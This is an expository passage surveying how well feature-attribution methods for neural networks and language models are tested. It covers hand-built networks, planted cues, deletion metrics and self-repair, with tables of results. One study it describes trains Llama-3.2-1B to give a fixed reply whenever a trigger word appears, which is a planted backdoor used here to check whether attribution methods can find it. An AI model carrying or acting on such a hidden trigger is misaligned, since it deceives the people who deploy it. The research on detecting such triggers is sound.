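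Some departures from Hao's expectation are not errors. The zeros on the two a's are correct for single deletions, as they were for "password" and "passcode". The score on the c also accurately measures the network's response to a vector of zeros, although no real string contains one. The methods that marked only the b in the automaton network are harder to defend. The b matters only because an a came before it, and those heatmaps don't mark any of the a's.

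The counting task was easier. Occlusion, gradient × input and integrated gradients gave positive scores to the symbol *a* and negative scores to *b*. Saliency gave every symbol a score of zero because Hao added the gradients of the two numbers that encode each symbol, one for *a* and one for *b*, and these gradients are equal and opposite.

LRP failed whenever the counter returned to zero. In "aabbb" this happens after four symbols, and LRP gave all four a score of zero because a counter at zero has no share of the output to pass back. Hao confirmed the cause by making the network slightly less exact, so the counter stopped just short of zero. At a setting where the network still answered every test string correctly, the percentage of strings with these zero scores fell from nearly 100% to 22%.

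The bracket network's units are so saturated that all three gradient-based methods returned only zeros. LRP did best. When brackets were still open, it marked the one that needed closing next, and often marked the others more faintly, in the order of the stack. This is the only case in Hao's experiments where a heatmap showed some of the hidden memory's structure.

Gradient-based scores can also differ between networks that are practically the same. Hao varied a constant $u$ in the counter network, where each step of the counter is $\tanh(u)$. Raising $u$ from 8 to 64 changes the step by less than 0.001 and does not change the answers, but the heatmaps from integrated gradients look different. A likely reason is that the method also evaluates the network on fractions of a symbol, which do not occur in real strings and for which $\tanh(u\alpha)$ depends heavily on $u$. For $\alpha = 0.05$,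 it is 0.38 when $u = 8$ and almost 1 when $u = 64$.

### Counting coloured pixels

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, argue for setting a network's weights by hand because a network trained on artificial data may not use all the features that determine the labels. They trained a network on images whose labels depended on objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. Anyone who assumed that it used both would have wrongly faulted an attribution method for ignoring the centre.

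Their own network has 17 layers and 675,033 hand-set parameters. It finds the most common colour among several patches on a plain background. A first module detects each target colour $(R, G, B)$ by computing

$$C(r, g, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

where $I_R(r)$ is 1 if the pixel's red value is exactly $R$ and 0 otherwise, and likewise for green and blue. The result is 1 only when all three match. Later layers add up the pixels of each colour, and the network converts the totals into probabilities. Every pixel of the chosen colour therefore counts equally for the answer, and every pixel of a competing colour counts against it.

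Zhang and colleagues compared each heatmap with these pixels and failed any method whose F1 fell below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the true background, a dark grey with the value 20 in each colour channel. Both failed when the baseline was black, the usual default, even though a person could barely tell it from the grey. LIME, which scores whole segments of an image, passed or failed depending on the software that drew the segments. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

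Whether the result with a black baseline counts as a failure depends partly on what the heatmap is meant to explain. Grey background pixels differ from black ones, and the network can respond unpredictably to colours it wasn't designed to handle, so the background may contribute to the difference between the network's output for this image and its output for a black one. But few people who look at a heatmap of coloured patches want that comparison. Zhang and colleagues say that their test can only expose unfaithful methods, and that passing it doesn't show a method to be faithful in general.

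### Unit tests for attribution methods

Programmers check software with unit tests, each of which exercises one small behaviour. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, do the same for attribution methods, with hand-built networks that each do one thing. They derive the expected scores by resetting inputs to a baseline, and measure a method's error as the average squared difference from those scores. Some of the results for the hand-built networks are:

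| Method | Weighted sum | One feature cancels another | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0.175 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0 | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.470 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| LIME (no penalty) | 0 | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Every method in the table handles the weighted sum. Most of the gap between KernelSHAP and the direct estimate of Shapley values is probably due to too few samples. With enough samples, KernelSHAP gives exact Shapley values, and the direct estimate had an error of only 0.010 on AND. Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's errors to its reliance on a linear model, but that can't be the whole explanation.

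In the cancellation test, one feature cancels the effect of another. A similar problem is common in reading intent, where a message demanding a password may be harmless because someone wants the message translated. In the hand-built network, the cancelling feature pushes hidden units to zero, where their slopes are also zero, so gradient-based methods give both features a score of zero.

Integrated gradients had an error of only 0.060 on a network that Lee and colleagues trained on the same data, even though that network was less accurate than the hand-built one. They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer slopes become zero at once. A method can therefore look worse on a hand-built network than on a trained one.

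DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline back through the network, had an error of 62.9 on a classifier with some irrelevant features. Captum, a widely used software library, had applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error to zero. Without a known mechanism, a user would have had little reason to suspect the software.

### Recovering a grammar from pairs of symbols

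Scores for pairs of symbols might describe a hidden stack better than scores for single symbols, since the stack matches brackets. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) tested this on small LSTMs trained to 100% accuracy. One LSTM learned to recognise strings whose first two symbols are the same. Another learned to recognise correctly nested round and square brackets, such as "([])()". The incorrect examples were correct strings with one symbol changed.

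For each symbol, they ranked its interactions with every other symbol and recorded the position of its true partner, from 0 for the weakest interaction to 1 for the strongest. Random scores would put the partner at about 0.5 on average. In the table, the Shapley interaction index is the averaged four-run difference described earlier, and Archipelago is the group method of Tsang and colleagues.

| Method and baseline | First two symbols the same | Nested brackets |
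|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction, zeros | 0.70 | 0.555 |
| Shapley interaction, correct strings | 1.00 | 0.921 |
| Shapley interaction, the other bracket type | not applicable | 1.000 |
| Integrated Hessians, zeros | 0.81 | 0.591 |
| Integrated Hessians, correct strings | 1.00 | 0.723 |
| Integrated Hessians, the other bracket type | not applicable | 0.837 |
| Archipelago, zeros | 0.30 | 0.466 |
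| Archipelago, correct strings | 0.24 | 0.250 |

The perfect result for brackets comes from a baseline that replaces each round bracket with a square one and vice versa. In a correct string, swapping one bracket of a matching pair breaks the string and swapping both repairs it, so the four-run difference is $1 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 2$. For two brackets that don't match each other, swapping both leaves two broken pairs, and the difference is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. The matching pair also has the higher value after averaging over the ways of swapping the remaining brackets. In "()[]", for example, the Shapley interaction index is 4/3 for a matching pair and 1/3 for a non-matching pair.

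Perfect accuracy alone doesn't prove that the LSTM tracked nesting. Changing one bracket always makes the numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type unequal, so a network that only compared those numbers would also have been right every time. But such a network would treat every closing bracket of the right type as an equally good partner for an opening bracket. The interaction scores identified the true partner, which suggests that the LSTM had also learned the nesting.

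This is the best evidence among these tests that attribution can recover a structure a network holds in memory. But the successful baseline requires knowing the rule in advance, and no one knows the equivalent of the "other bracket type" for a sentence with hostile intent. A baseline that drew the missing brackets from strings consistent with the remaining ones did almost as well, at 0.989, but it requires a good model of the data.

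The results didn't carry over to ordinary English. Jumelet and Zuidema trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then applied the methods to it. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on in a parse of the sentence. The best combination scored 0.757. For the Shapley interaction index, the zero baseline was the best of the four they tried, although it had done badly on brackets. RoBERTa may account for part of the shortfall, since nobody knows how much it relies on these dependencies between words.

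### Planted words

Training a model on data with a planted cue is less certain than setting weights by hand, but it works on ordinary models and text. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted made-up tokens into film reviews and Wikipedia comments and let those tokens determine the label. They used three types of cue:

- *Single token.* One token means label 0 and another means label 1.
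- *Token in context.* One of the same tokens determines the label, but only if another special token is also present.
- *Ordered pair.* Both tokens appear, and the label depends on which comes first.

The researchers added these examples to the original data, making it a fifth larger, and trained LSTMs and BERT on the mixture. To confirm that the models had learned the cue, the researchers tested them on examples where only the cue predicted the label. They were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained only on the original data were right half the time.

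A method's precision is the share of the cue's tokens that appear at the top of its ranking, looking at one token for the single-token cue and two for the others. Averaged over the three datasets, the precision of some of the better versions of each method was:

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient vector | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
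| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

(Integrated gradients used a mask token as the baseline for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text.)

The simplest method was the best for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. Small choices in how a method was applied mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient vector, instead of taking the vector's length, reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. Integrated gradients scored 0.10 on one of the ordered-pair datasets when the baseline was a padding token and the outputs were probabilities.

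Adding a second token lowered most of the scores. A precision of about 0.5 can mean that a method regularly finds one token of the pair and misses the other. On the LSTM, gradient × input found every single-token cue but only 35% of the tokens in one of the context datasets. Testing the method with only one planted word would have led a developer to trust it far too much.

Even a heatmap with perfect precision doesn't show the rule. For the ordered pair, it highlights the same two tokens whichever comes first, so the analyst still has to discover that their order determines the label. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that such scores don't reveal a model's logic. They also chose word-based cues because they doubted people could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlights.

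Results from a model newer than BERT and LSTMs suggest a different ranking. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from 2024, to give a fixed reply whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. One version did this more reliably but was somewhat worse at other tasks. On that version, deleting one token at a time assigned all of the credit to the trigger word, while sampled Shapley values assigned it 67%, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP 14% and integrated gradients 4%.

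On the less reliable version, the best method put only 8% of the credit on the trigger. It is unclear how much of that shortfall comes from the methods, because that version may also have responded to other words. The methods ranked in the same order on both versions, so deletion is the safer choice for a one-word cue. Lee and colleagues didn't report results for the length of the gradient vector, which had worked well on BERT.

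A cue made of common words is much less noticeable than a made-up token. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) gave beer reviews random labels. They then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative, so that only the articles predicted the labels. An LSTM with an attention layer, which weights the positions of a text before combining them, learned the cue with over 97% accuracy.

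Some researchers read attention weights as a heatmap. In a test where the articles ("a" and "the") throughout a review matched its label, they made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention on average over 11 training runs. In a harder version, only the articles in the second half of a review matched the label, while those in the first half were randomly set to all "a" or all "the". The informative articles then received 12.0% of the attention and the uninformative ones 12.6%.

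Those weights are a poor guide to which words the model used, but the attention layer may still be working correctly. It weights the LSTM's hidden states, each of which also contains information from neighbouring words, so the model could identify the article in a review by attending to the noun beside it. The result is therefore evidence against reading attention weights as scores for words, but it isn't direct evidence against gradient-based or perturbation-based methods.

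### Planted marks in images

Zhou and colleagues tested feature attribution methods on images. They used photographs of pairs of similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and altered the images in one class by adding a watermark, blur, or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. A network that is nearly always right must then rely on the altered region, so nearly all of the attribution should fall there.

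None of the five methods tested, which included saliency, LIME and SHAP, consistently came close. SHAP did best, giving the region an average of 69% of the attribution when the region covered 40% of the image. As with the missing greeting, the methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the reason for the answer.

They also made the labels agree with the species with a probability $r$, so that the bird itself became informative again. For a network that is always right, the Shapley value of the altered region, measured by its contribution to accuracy, must then be at least

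$$1.5 - r$$

of the total. This is 100% when the bird is useless ($r = 0.5$) and 50% when the bird alone would be enough ($r = 1$). SHAP's scores for the watermark fell as $r$ rose, as they should. For the other alterations they showed no such trend, even though SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values.

SHAP assigned a greater share of the attribution to larger watermarks, although the networks relied on small ones too. The 2026 study cited by Haufe and colleagues also found that attribution depended more on how much a feature stood out than on how informative it was. This is a serious weakness in a tool for finding hidden cues, because a person can usually spot a large watermark without help.

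### When several parts of an image matter

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, varied the complexity of the rule. Their images contain up to three white objects on a black background: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. In the simplest settings, a network learns to respond to the large box alone or to the letter alone. In one complex setting, its output is positive only if both boxes are present. In another, the output depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter if it is absent.

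They confirmed each rule by testing the trained network on new images that differed in a single object. These tests are stronger evidence than accuracy alone because they show that the network responds to the intended objects and ignores the rest.

They then tested ten attribution methods by measuring how much the highlighted area overlapped with the objects that mattered. The overlap is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, and a value above 0.5 counted as correct. When one object mattered, most methods did reasonably well on average, though all of them failed on some images. When several mattered, no method's average overlap reached 0.5 in any setting. Performance also fell when the images contained more objects, even if the rule hadn't changed.

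The heatmaps for different complex rules looked much the same. This is worse for an analyst than a missed object, because the analyst usually doesn't know the rule and hopes to learn it from the heatmap. A model that judges intent is probably more like the complex settings, since a word such as "translate" can determine how much a demand matters.

### A password in a long document

Long inputs cause a separate problem. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a made-up password in a long passage of unrelated text and asked LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 language model, to repeat it. When it answered correctly, they computed what share of each attribution method's total score fell on the instructions, the sentence with the password and the final question. The rest fell on text irrelevant to the answer.

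The methods tested included some based on gradients, attention, Shapley values and linear models. Even in the shortest prompts, more than half of the score went to irrelevant text. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, several methods gave results close to those from giving every token the same score. At 10,000 tokens, more than 90% of the score could go to irrelevant text.

The attribution may be better than the 90% figure suggests. If 100 relevant tokens each get ten times the score of an irrelevant token, the irrelevant text gets 47% of the total score in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 91% in a prompt of 10,000. The ranking is perfect in both cases, and an analyst who looked only at the highest scores would find the password. The share of misplaced credit therefore grows partly because longer prompts contain more irrelevant tokens, each with a small score.

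An example heatmap shows high scores on common words such as "the" and on punctuation, so the ranking was wrong too. Complete methods have a further difficulty with long prompts, which spread a fixed total over thousands of tokens.

The evidence also doesn't fully support the claim that the unrelated text had no influence. A correct answer shows that the text didn't mislead the model, but the text could still have changed the probability of that answer. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues put three contradictory passwords in one prompt and found that the model favoured whichever came first, so the position of a sentence can affect the output. They also use the test to promote their own method, which learns how much extra attention each token needs to make the answer more likely. They report that it is 10% to 30% more accurate than the others.

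### Planted cues and intent

A sceptic could object that these tests say little about latent properties. A planted cue is usually a strange word or a mark in a fixed place, and a simple, fixed rule connects it to the label. Intent has no fixed place in a message and can take almost any wording, and a writer with bad intentions may try to hide them. The tests differ a good deal in how far this objection applies to them:

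| Test | What determines the output | Does the model have to keep track of a hidden state? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set LSTMs, Hao | A count, an automaton's state or a stack | Yes, and its form is known exactly |
| Nested brackets, Jumelet and Zuidema | Which brackets match | Yes, but its form is inferred from behaviour |
| Coloured pixels, Zhang and colleagues | Totals of visible pixels | Only a running total |
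| Hand-built rules, Lee and colleagues | A few table columns | No |
| Trigger word, Lee and colleagues | One visible word | No |
| Made-up tokens, Bastings and colleagues | One or two visible tokens, sometimes in order | Only which token has appeared |
| Articles and altered photographs, Zhou and colleagues | Visible words or regions | No |
| Letters and boxes, Kim and colleagues | Up to three visible objects | No, but one object can decide which others count |
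| Hidden password, Zhang and colleagues | One visible sentence | No |

One defense of these tests is that an easy test is still useful if a method fails it. If a method can't find a trigger word in a prompt, we have no reason to trust it with sarcasm or a veiled threat. This argument is good but limited, and it rules out integrated gradients with a blank-token baseline as a default for models like the Llama that Lee and colleagues trained.

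A method that fails on one model may work on another. The gradient's length found planted words in BERT but often missed them in an LSTM. Integrated gradients did worse on a hand-built cancellation than on a trained one, and the baseline that worked best for brackets did not work best for English. A developer therefore can't choose a method from a published ranking. Zhou and colleagues recommend first training a model that must use a known cue and checking that the planned method finds it. The cue should resemble the suspected one as closely as possible, so a developer who suspects framing words should plant a word that changes what another word means.

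The objection applies more strongly to successes. In the two-token cues, the effect of a planted word depended only on whether another planted word was present or which of the two came first, whereas whether "kill" is a sign of harm can depend on anything else in the message. The tests with a hidden state resemble intent more closely, because many different strings can put a network in the same state. Most single-symbol scores performed worst on these tests, and pair scores succeeded only with a well-chosen baseline.

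Even these states are much simpler than an estimate of what someone wants. Nobody can specify exactly which messages come from a thief, as Hao could for strings that leave a bracket open, so a researcher can't say in advance which words a correct heatmap should highlight.

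## Tests that delete or mask features

Even when nobody can say which words a correct heatmap should highlight, a researcher can delete the words it does highlight and see whether the output changes. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, note that most quantitative tests of faithfulness work this way. The two standard measures come from DeYoung and colleagues, who proposed them in 2020. If $R$ is the set of features with the highest scores, then

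$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x^{R})$$

where $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without those features and $x^{R}$ is the input with only those features. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the output should drop when the important words go. Sufficiency should be low, because the important words should be enough on their own. (Some papers, including the one by Zhao and Aletras, reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.)

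The three-word filter gave its message a 0.993 probability of being malicious. Suppose a heatmap ranks "password" and "urgent" highest. Without those two words, the probability is 0.119, so comprehensiveness is 0.874. With only those two words, it is 0.998, so sufficiency is −0.004. A heatmap that ranked "urgent" and "thanks" highest would do much worse, with a comprehensiveness of 0.041 and a sufficiency of 0.262.

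The size of $R$ is arbitrary, so researchers usually average over several sizes. If we remove one, two and then all three words, the average drop is 0.620 when we start with "password" and 0.570 when we start with "urgent". Saliency gets the lower score because it ranks "urgent" first, and the test measures the effect of deleting words rather than the effect of small edits.

### When a message signals intent twice

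Suppose a thief writes "Send me your password" at the top of a message and "I still need your login" at the bottom. The filter again follows the OR rule, returning 0.95 if the message contains at least one demand and 0.05 otherwise. A good heatmap would highlight both demands.

If $R$ has room for only one of the demands, comprehensiveness is zero, just as it would be if the heatmap had picked the greeting. Sufficiency separates the two heatmaps because keeping one demand preserves the whole output, while keeping only the greeting loses 0.90. The pattern reverses when the filter needs two cues together, such as a payment request and a change of bank. Removing either cue produces the full drop, but keeping only one looks like a failure.

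A larger $R$ solves the problem when there are two demands, but the analyst seldom knows how often a writer repeated the point. For the user who mentioned the poisoning plan ten times, comprehensiveness stays at zero until $R$ contains all ten statements. Repeated words also use up places in $R$. Zhao and Aletras show a medical abstract about the drug aliskiren where DeepLIFT's top fifth of the words included several copies of "aliskiren", "from" and "in".

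### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to deletion tests is that they run the model on text it was never trained to handle. A filter trained on whole emails has probably never received "Send me your today". If its output drops after the deletion, the cause may be the missing word or the broken sentence.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this happens with two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model. They had fine-tuned one version to classify text, and the other was a general assistant. They counted an altered film-review sentence as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original sentences. With occlusion choosing which words to replace, the share of unnatural sentences was:

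| What replaced the chosen words | Fine-tuned classifier | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | 2.3% | 32.8% |
| An unknown-word token | 1.8% | 97.3% |
| A mask token | 0.5% | 93.3% |
| Nothing, but the model could not attend to the words | 0.1% | 62.6% |
| New words from another language model | 0.9–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute the classifier's low figures to fine-tuning, citing earlier evidence that it makes a model less sensitive to style. The low figures therefore don't mean that the classifier's altered sentences read well. But the assistant's figures are a serious problem, because people increasingly use general assistants to judge intent without fine-tuning them for the task.

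### Rewriting the words instead of deleting them

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh replaced the words that an attribution method ranks highest with natural text. They trained a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a sentence so that the result fits a given label. To test an attribution method, they blank out the top 10% of the words and have the editor fill the gaps in a way meant to change the classifier's answer. If the answer stays the same, they blank out another 10%, up to half the text. A more faithful method should need fewer replaced words to change the answer.

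For the fine-tuned classifier on short film reviews, with one of the three editors, about 33% of the words had to be changed when they were chosen by the length of the gradient vector, compared with 36% for occlusion, 41% for gradient × input and 45% for random choice. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients were no better than random choice. The advantage was smaller for the assistant, at 41% for occlusion and 45% for random choice, and on news articles no method consistently beat random choice.

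The result for integrated gradients is weak evidence against the method, because the researchers approximated the integral with only five steps and used a baseline of zeros. A more basic problem is that the editor is given the answer it has to produce. In a positive review, it might change "a lovely film" to "a lovely failure", which could change the classifier's answer even if the classifier had ignored "film". The test then measures where new evidence has the most effect, which may not be where the classifier originally found its evidence. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a related risk, that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the classifier.

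Natural rewrites don't solve the problem of repeated cues either. If the editor turns the thief's first demand into a harmless sentence, the second demand still triggers the filter. Rewriting can also change the writer's apparent intent, which is a useful but separate test.

### Training the model on masked inputs

Another reply to the objection is to train the model on masked inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this with the language model Steerling-8B. During training, a random share of the tokens, from none to all of them, is replaced with a mask token, and the model learns to predict the originals. An attribution method can then use the mask token as its baseline without giving the model an unfamiliar input.

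Their definition of faithfulness has two parts. *Agreement* means that the scores predict the effects of a specified set of interventions to within a tolerance $\xi$:

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \leq \xi$$

where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the change in the model's score for output $y$ when someone carries out the intervention, and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change that the attribution implies. *Validity* means that the model's training covered those interventions. By this standard, an ordinary deletion test fails on validity, and a gradient fails on agreement if the analyst wants to know what happens when a word disappears.

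Naming the interventions is useful because the same scores can pass for one set and fail for another. Madsen and colleagues define a word's attribution as the change in output when a mask replaces it, so the scores automatically match the effects of masking single words. But the thief's two demands both score zero, so an analyst who adds the scores would predict no change from masking both demands, when the true change is 0.90.

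A model trained with masks learns to guess what they hide, although Madsen and colleagues describe the mask as a learned sign that there is no information at a position. In "Send me your [mask] so I can log in", most readers would guess "password", and a good model should too. Masking the word may then barely change the output, even though the model relied on it. Steerling-8B, which was trained with masking, scored within about 10% of the average of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But an analyst who has to explain an existing model can't retrain it this way.

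### Comparison with random deletions

An analyst who can't retrain the model can at least compare the highlighted words with random ones. If both sets leave equally broken text, the damage should affect both results in much the same way. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build their test on this idea. They keep only the top fifth of the words and compute the share of the prediction that survives:

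$$\frac{f(x^R) - f(\varnothing)}{f(x) - f(\varnothing)}$$

where $f(\varnothing)$ is the output for an empty input. In their worked example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a probability of 0.78 of being positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" the probability is 0.72, and with nothing it is 0.50, so 79% of the prediction survives. They repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of the same size. If the highlighted words beat 46 of them, the win rate is 92%.

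They also vary what happens to the other words. In one version they delete them, and in the other they replace them with passages from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out words that name the answer. These are some of the win rates, with attention weights or gradients as the attribution method:

| Model and task | Attribution | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
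| Llama 3.2, same task | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, same task | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

In the first two rows, attention does slightly better than the gradient under deletion and far worse under replacement, so the choice of method depends on whether the test deletes features or replaces them. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both figures and treating a large difference between them as uncertainty. The difference of 44 percentage points is an outlier; the median for attention on the three datasets of shorter texts was 1.7 points.

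Replacing passages also causes problems, because the new passages have their own meaning. If the rest of a thief's message is replaced with text from other people's mail, that text may contain another demand or suggest that the thief's demand is a joke.

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had a win rate below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that nearly a third of the explanations were worse than random. This overstates the result, because 16 of the 18 had win rates between 40% and 50%, some as high as 49.6%. The results still show that many of these heatmaps were no better than a random selection, which a researcher who looked only at the drop in output would have missed.

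Basu and Chakraborty also compared win rates with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. For three models on the sentence task, the correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value. This fits the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility but doesn't prove that the two are unrelated in general, since random error in either measure pushes a correlation toward zero. One of the models, GPT-2, was also right only about a third of the time on this three-way task, so it may have made little sensible use of the evidence.

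### Scores that depend on how many words survive

Zhao and Aletras proposed removing words only partly, by randomly setting entries of each word's vector to zero. A word with an attribution score of 0.9 keeps about 90% of its entries when the test retains important words, and about 10% when it removes them. This avoids a sharp cut-off between the top words and the rest, and uses the size of each score as well as the ranking.

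To check the new measures, they counted how often each one ranked a real attribution method above random scores. Soft comprehensiveness did so 53% of the time, compared with 39% for the ordinary version, and soft sufficiency did so 46% of the time, compared with 35%. These are improvements, but choosing at random would give 50%. Ties may account for part of the shortfall, because they don't count as ranking the real method higher.

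Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in a later version of these measures, which zeroes whole word vectors. Since each score is the probability of keeping a word, a method whose scores are high on average keeps more of the text. On long film reviews with a Llama model, the results were:

| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
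|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing (blanks a word's contribution to attention) | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM (their own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second because they kept 80 words. Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

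$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04 average 0.34. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.5 and keep the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results.

After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested. The comprehensiveness results were less clear, because random scores still beat three of the eight methods on one model. Grad-ELLM had the best average on that model, but its lead came from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the normalised measure goes well above 1. Attention and value zeroing did better than Grad-ELLM on average across the other four datasets.

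Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or whether the model needs the surrounding context. For intent, the second explanation is plausible, since "kill" and "process" mean little without the rest of the question. The correction also assumes scores between 0 and 1, so it doesn't naturally handle negative scores, such as the one a word like "translate" should get for making a demand harmless.

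### When the network compensates for a removal

Even if only part of a network used a cue, removing that part may have little effect because other parts take over, which researchers call *self-repair*. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of self-repair inside the attention layers of language models.

An attention layer gives each position in the text a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values at those positions. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing the first position's score moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing the first two scores moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

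Gradients miss the cue for the same reason. If $s_j$ is the weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is how strongly the output $z$ responds to that weight, then the slope for the score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s_k g_k\Big)$$

The term in brackets is the difference between one position and the weighted average of all positions. It is zero when every position with a large weight contains the same information.

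GIM, short for gradient interaction modifications, changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It recomputes the attention weights as if they were spread more evenly. Weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the slope for the first position more than doubles because the average now includes more of the third.
- It treats the scaling factor in each normalisation layer as fixed. Otherwise the layer can hide a loss by amplifying whatever remains.
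- Where the network multiplies two quantities, it halves the gradient, so that they share the credit.

Edin and colleagues use Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad to defend crediting both positions. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would have been fatal, both are responsible, although he would have died even if only one of them had fired. By the same reasoning, a heatmap should credit both of the thief's demands, but not a part of the network that contributes only after someone has removed another part. This argument is persuasive if the analyst wants to know what contributed to the decision, but not if the analyst wants to know what a single deletion would do.

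In tests on seven language models and six datasets, including one on hate speech, GIM did best in most combinations of model and dataset. On a fact-checking dataset with the smallest Llama model, GIM's comprehensiveness was 0.62, slightly above the 0.60 for AttnLRP (a version of LRP for attention layers) and well above the older methods, gradient × input (0.39) and integrated gradients (0.28).

The evidence is partly circular, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency also depend on removing words from a network that can compensate for their loss. Averaging over increasingly large removals helps, since a method that ranks both redundant cues near the top gets credit once both are gone. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that correcting for self-repair caused the improvement. Spreading the attention weights also affects the gradient in other ways, and it sometimes made the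 results worse on one of the Qwen models.

### One decisive passage or many small cues

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution methods on two tasks, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In the first, the model answered questions about a paragraph, and each answer depended on a single phrase. In the second, it judged whether a film review was positive or negative, which depended on evidence throughout the text.

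Jantsch and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer as they removed more and more of the top words, and again as they kept more and more of them. The total below is the average for keeping minus the average for removing, in percentage points, so higher is better. They proposed the last method in the table themselves.

| Method | Question answering | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 1.8 | 1.5 |
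| Gradient × input | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Layer-wise target propagation takes the vector the network uses to score the answer, passes it backward through a linearised copy of the network, and compares the result with each word's embedding. It did only slightly better than average attention on question answering, but much better on reviews. Jantsch and colleagues attribute the large lead on reviews to the method's tracking both where the network attends and what information it moves. They report the same ordering on five other models. Researchers who have no method of their own in the comparison still need to confirm the result.

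The low totals for film reviews don't prove that the other methods were less faithful there. When the researchers removed random words from the reviews, the average was still 84, compared with 51 for question answering. Many of the remaining words in a review express the same sentiment. The researchers also left the instructions in place, so the model could guess between two answers with the whole review gone. Both factors limit how much the output can change, even when an accurate heatmap determines which words are removed. The test also replaced words with zero vectors, which Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge may create unnatural inputs.

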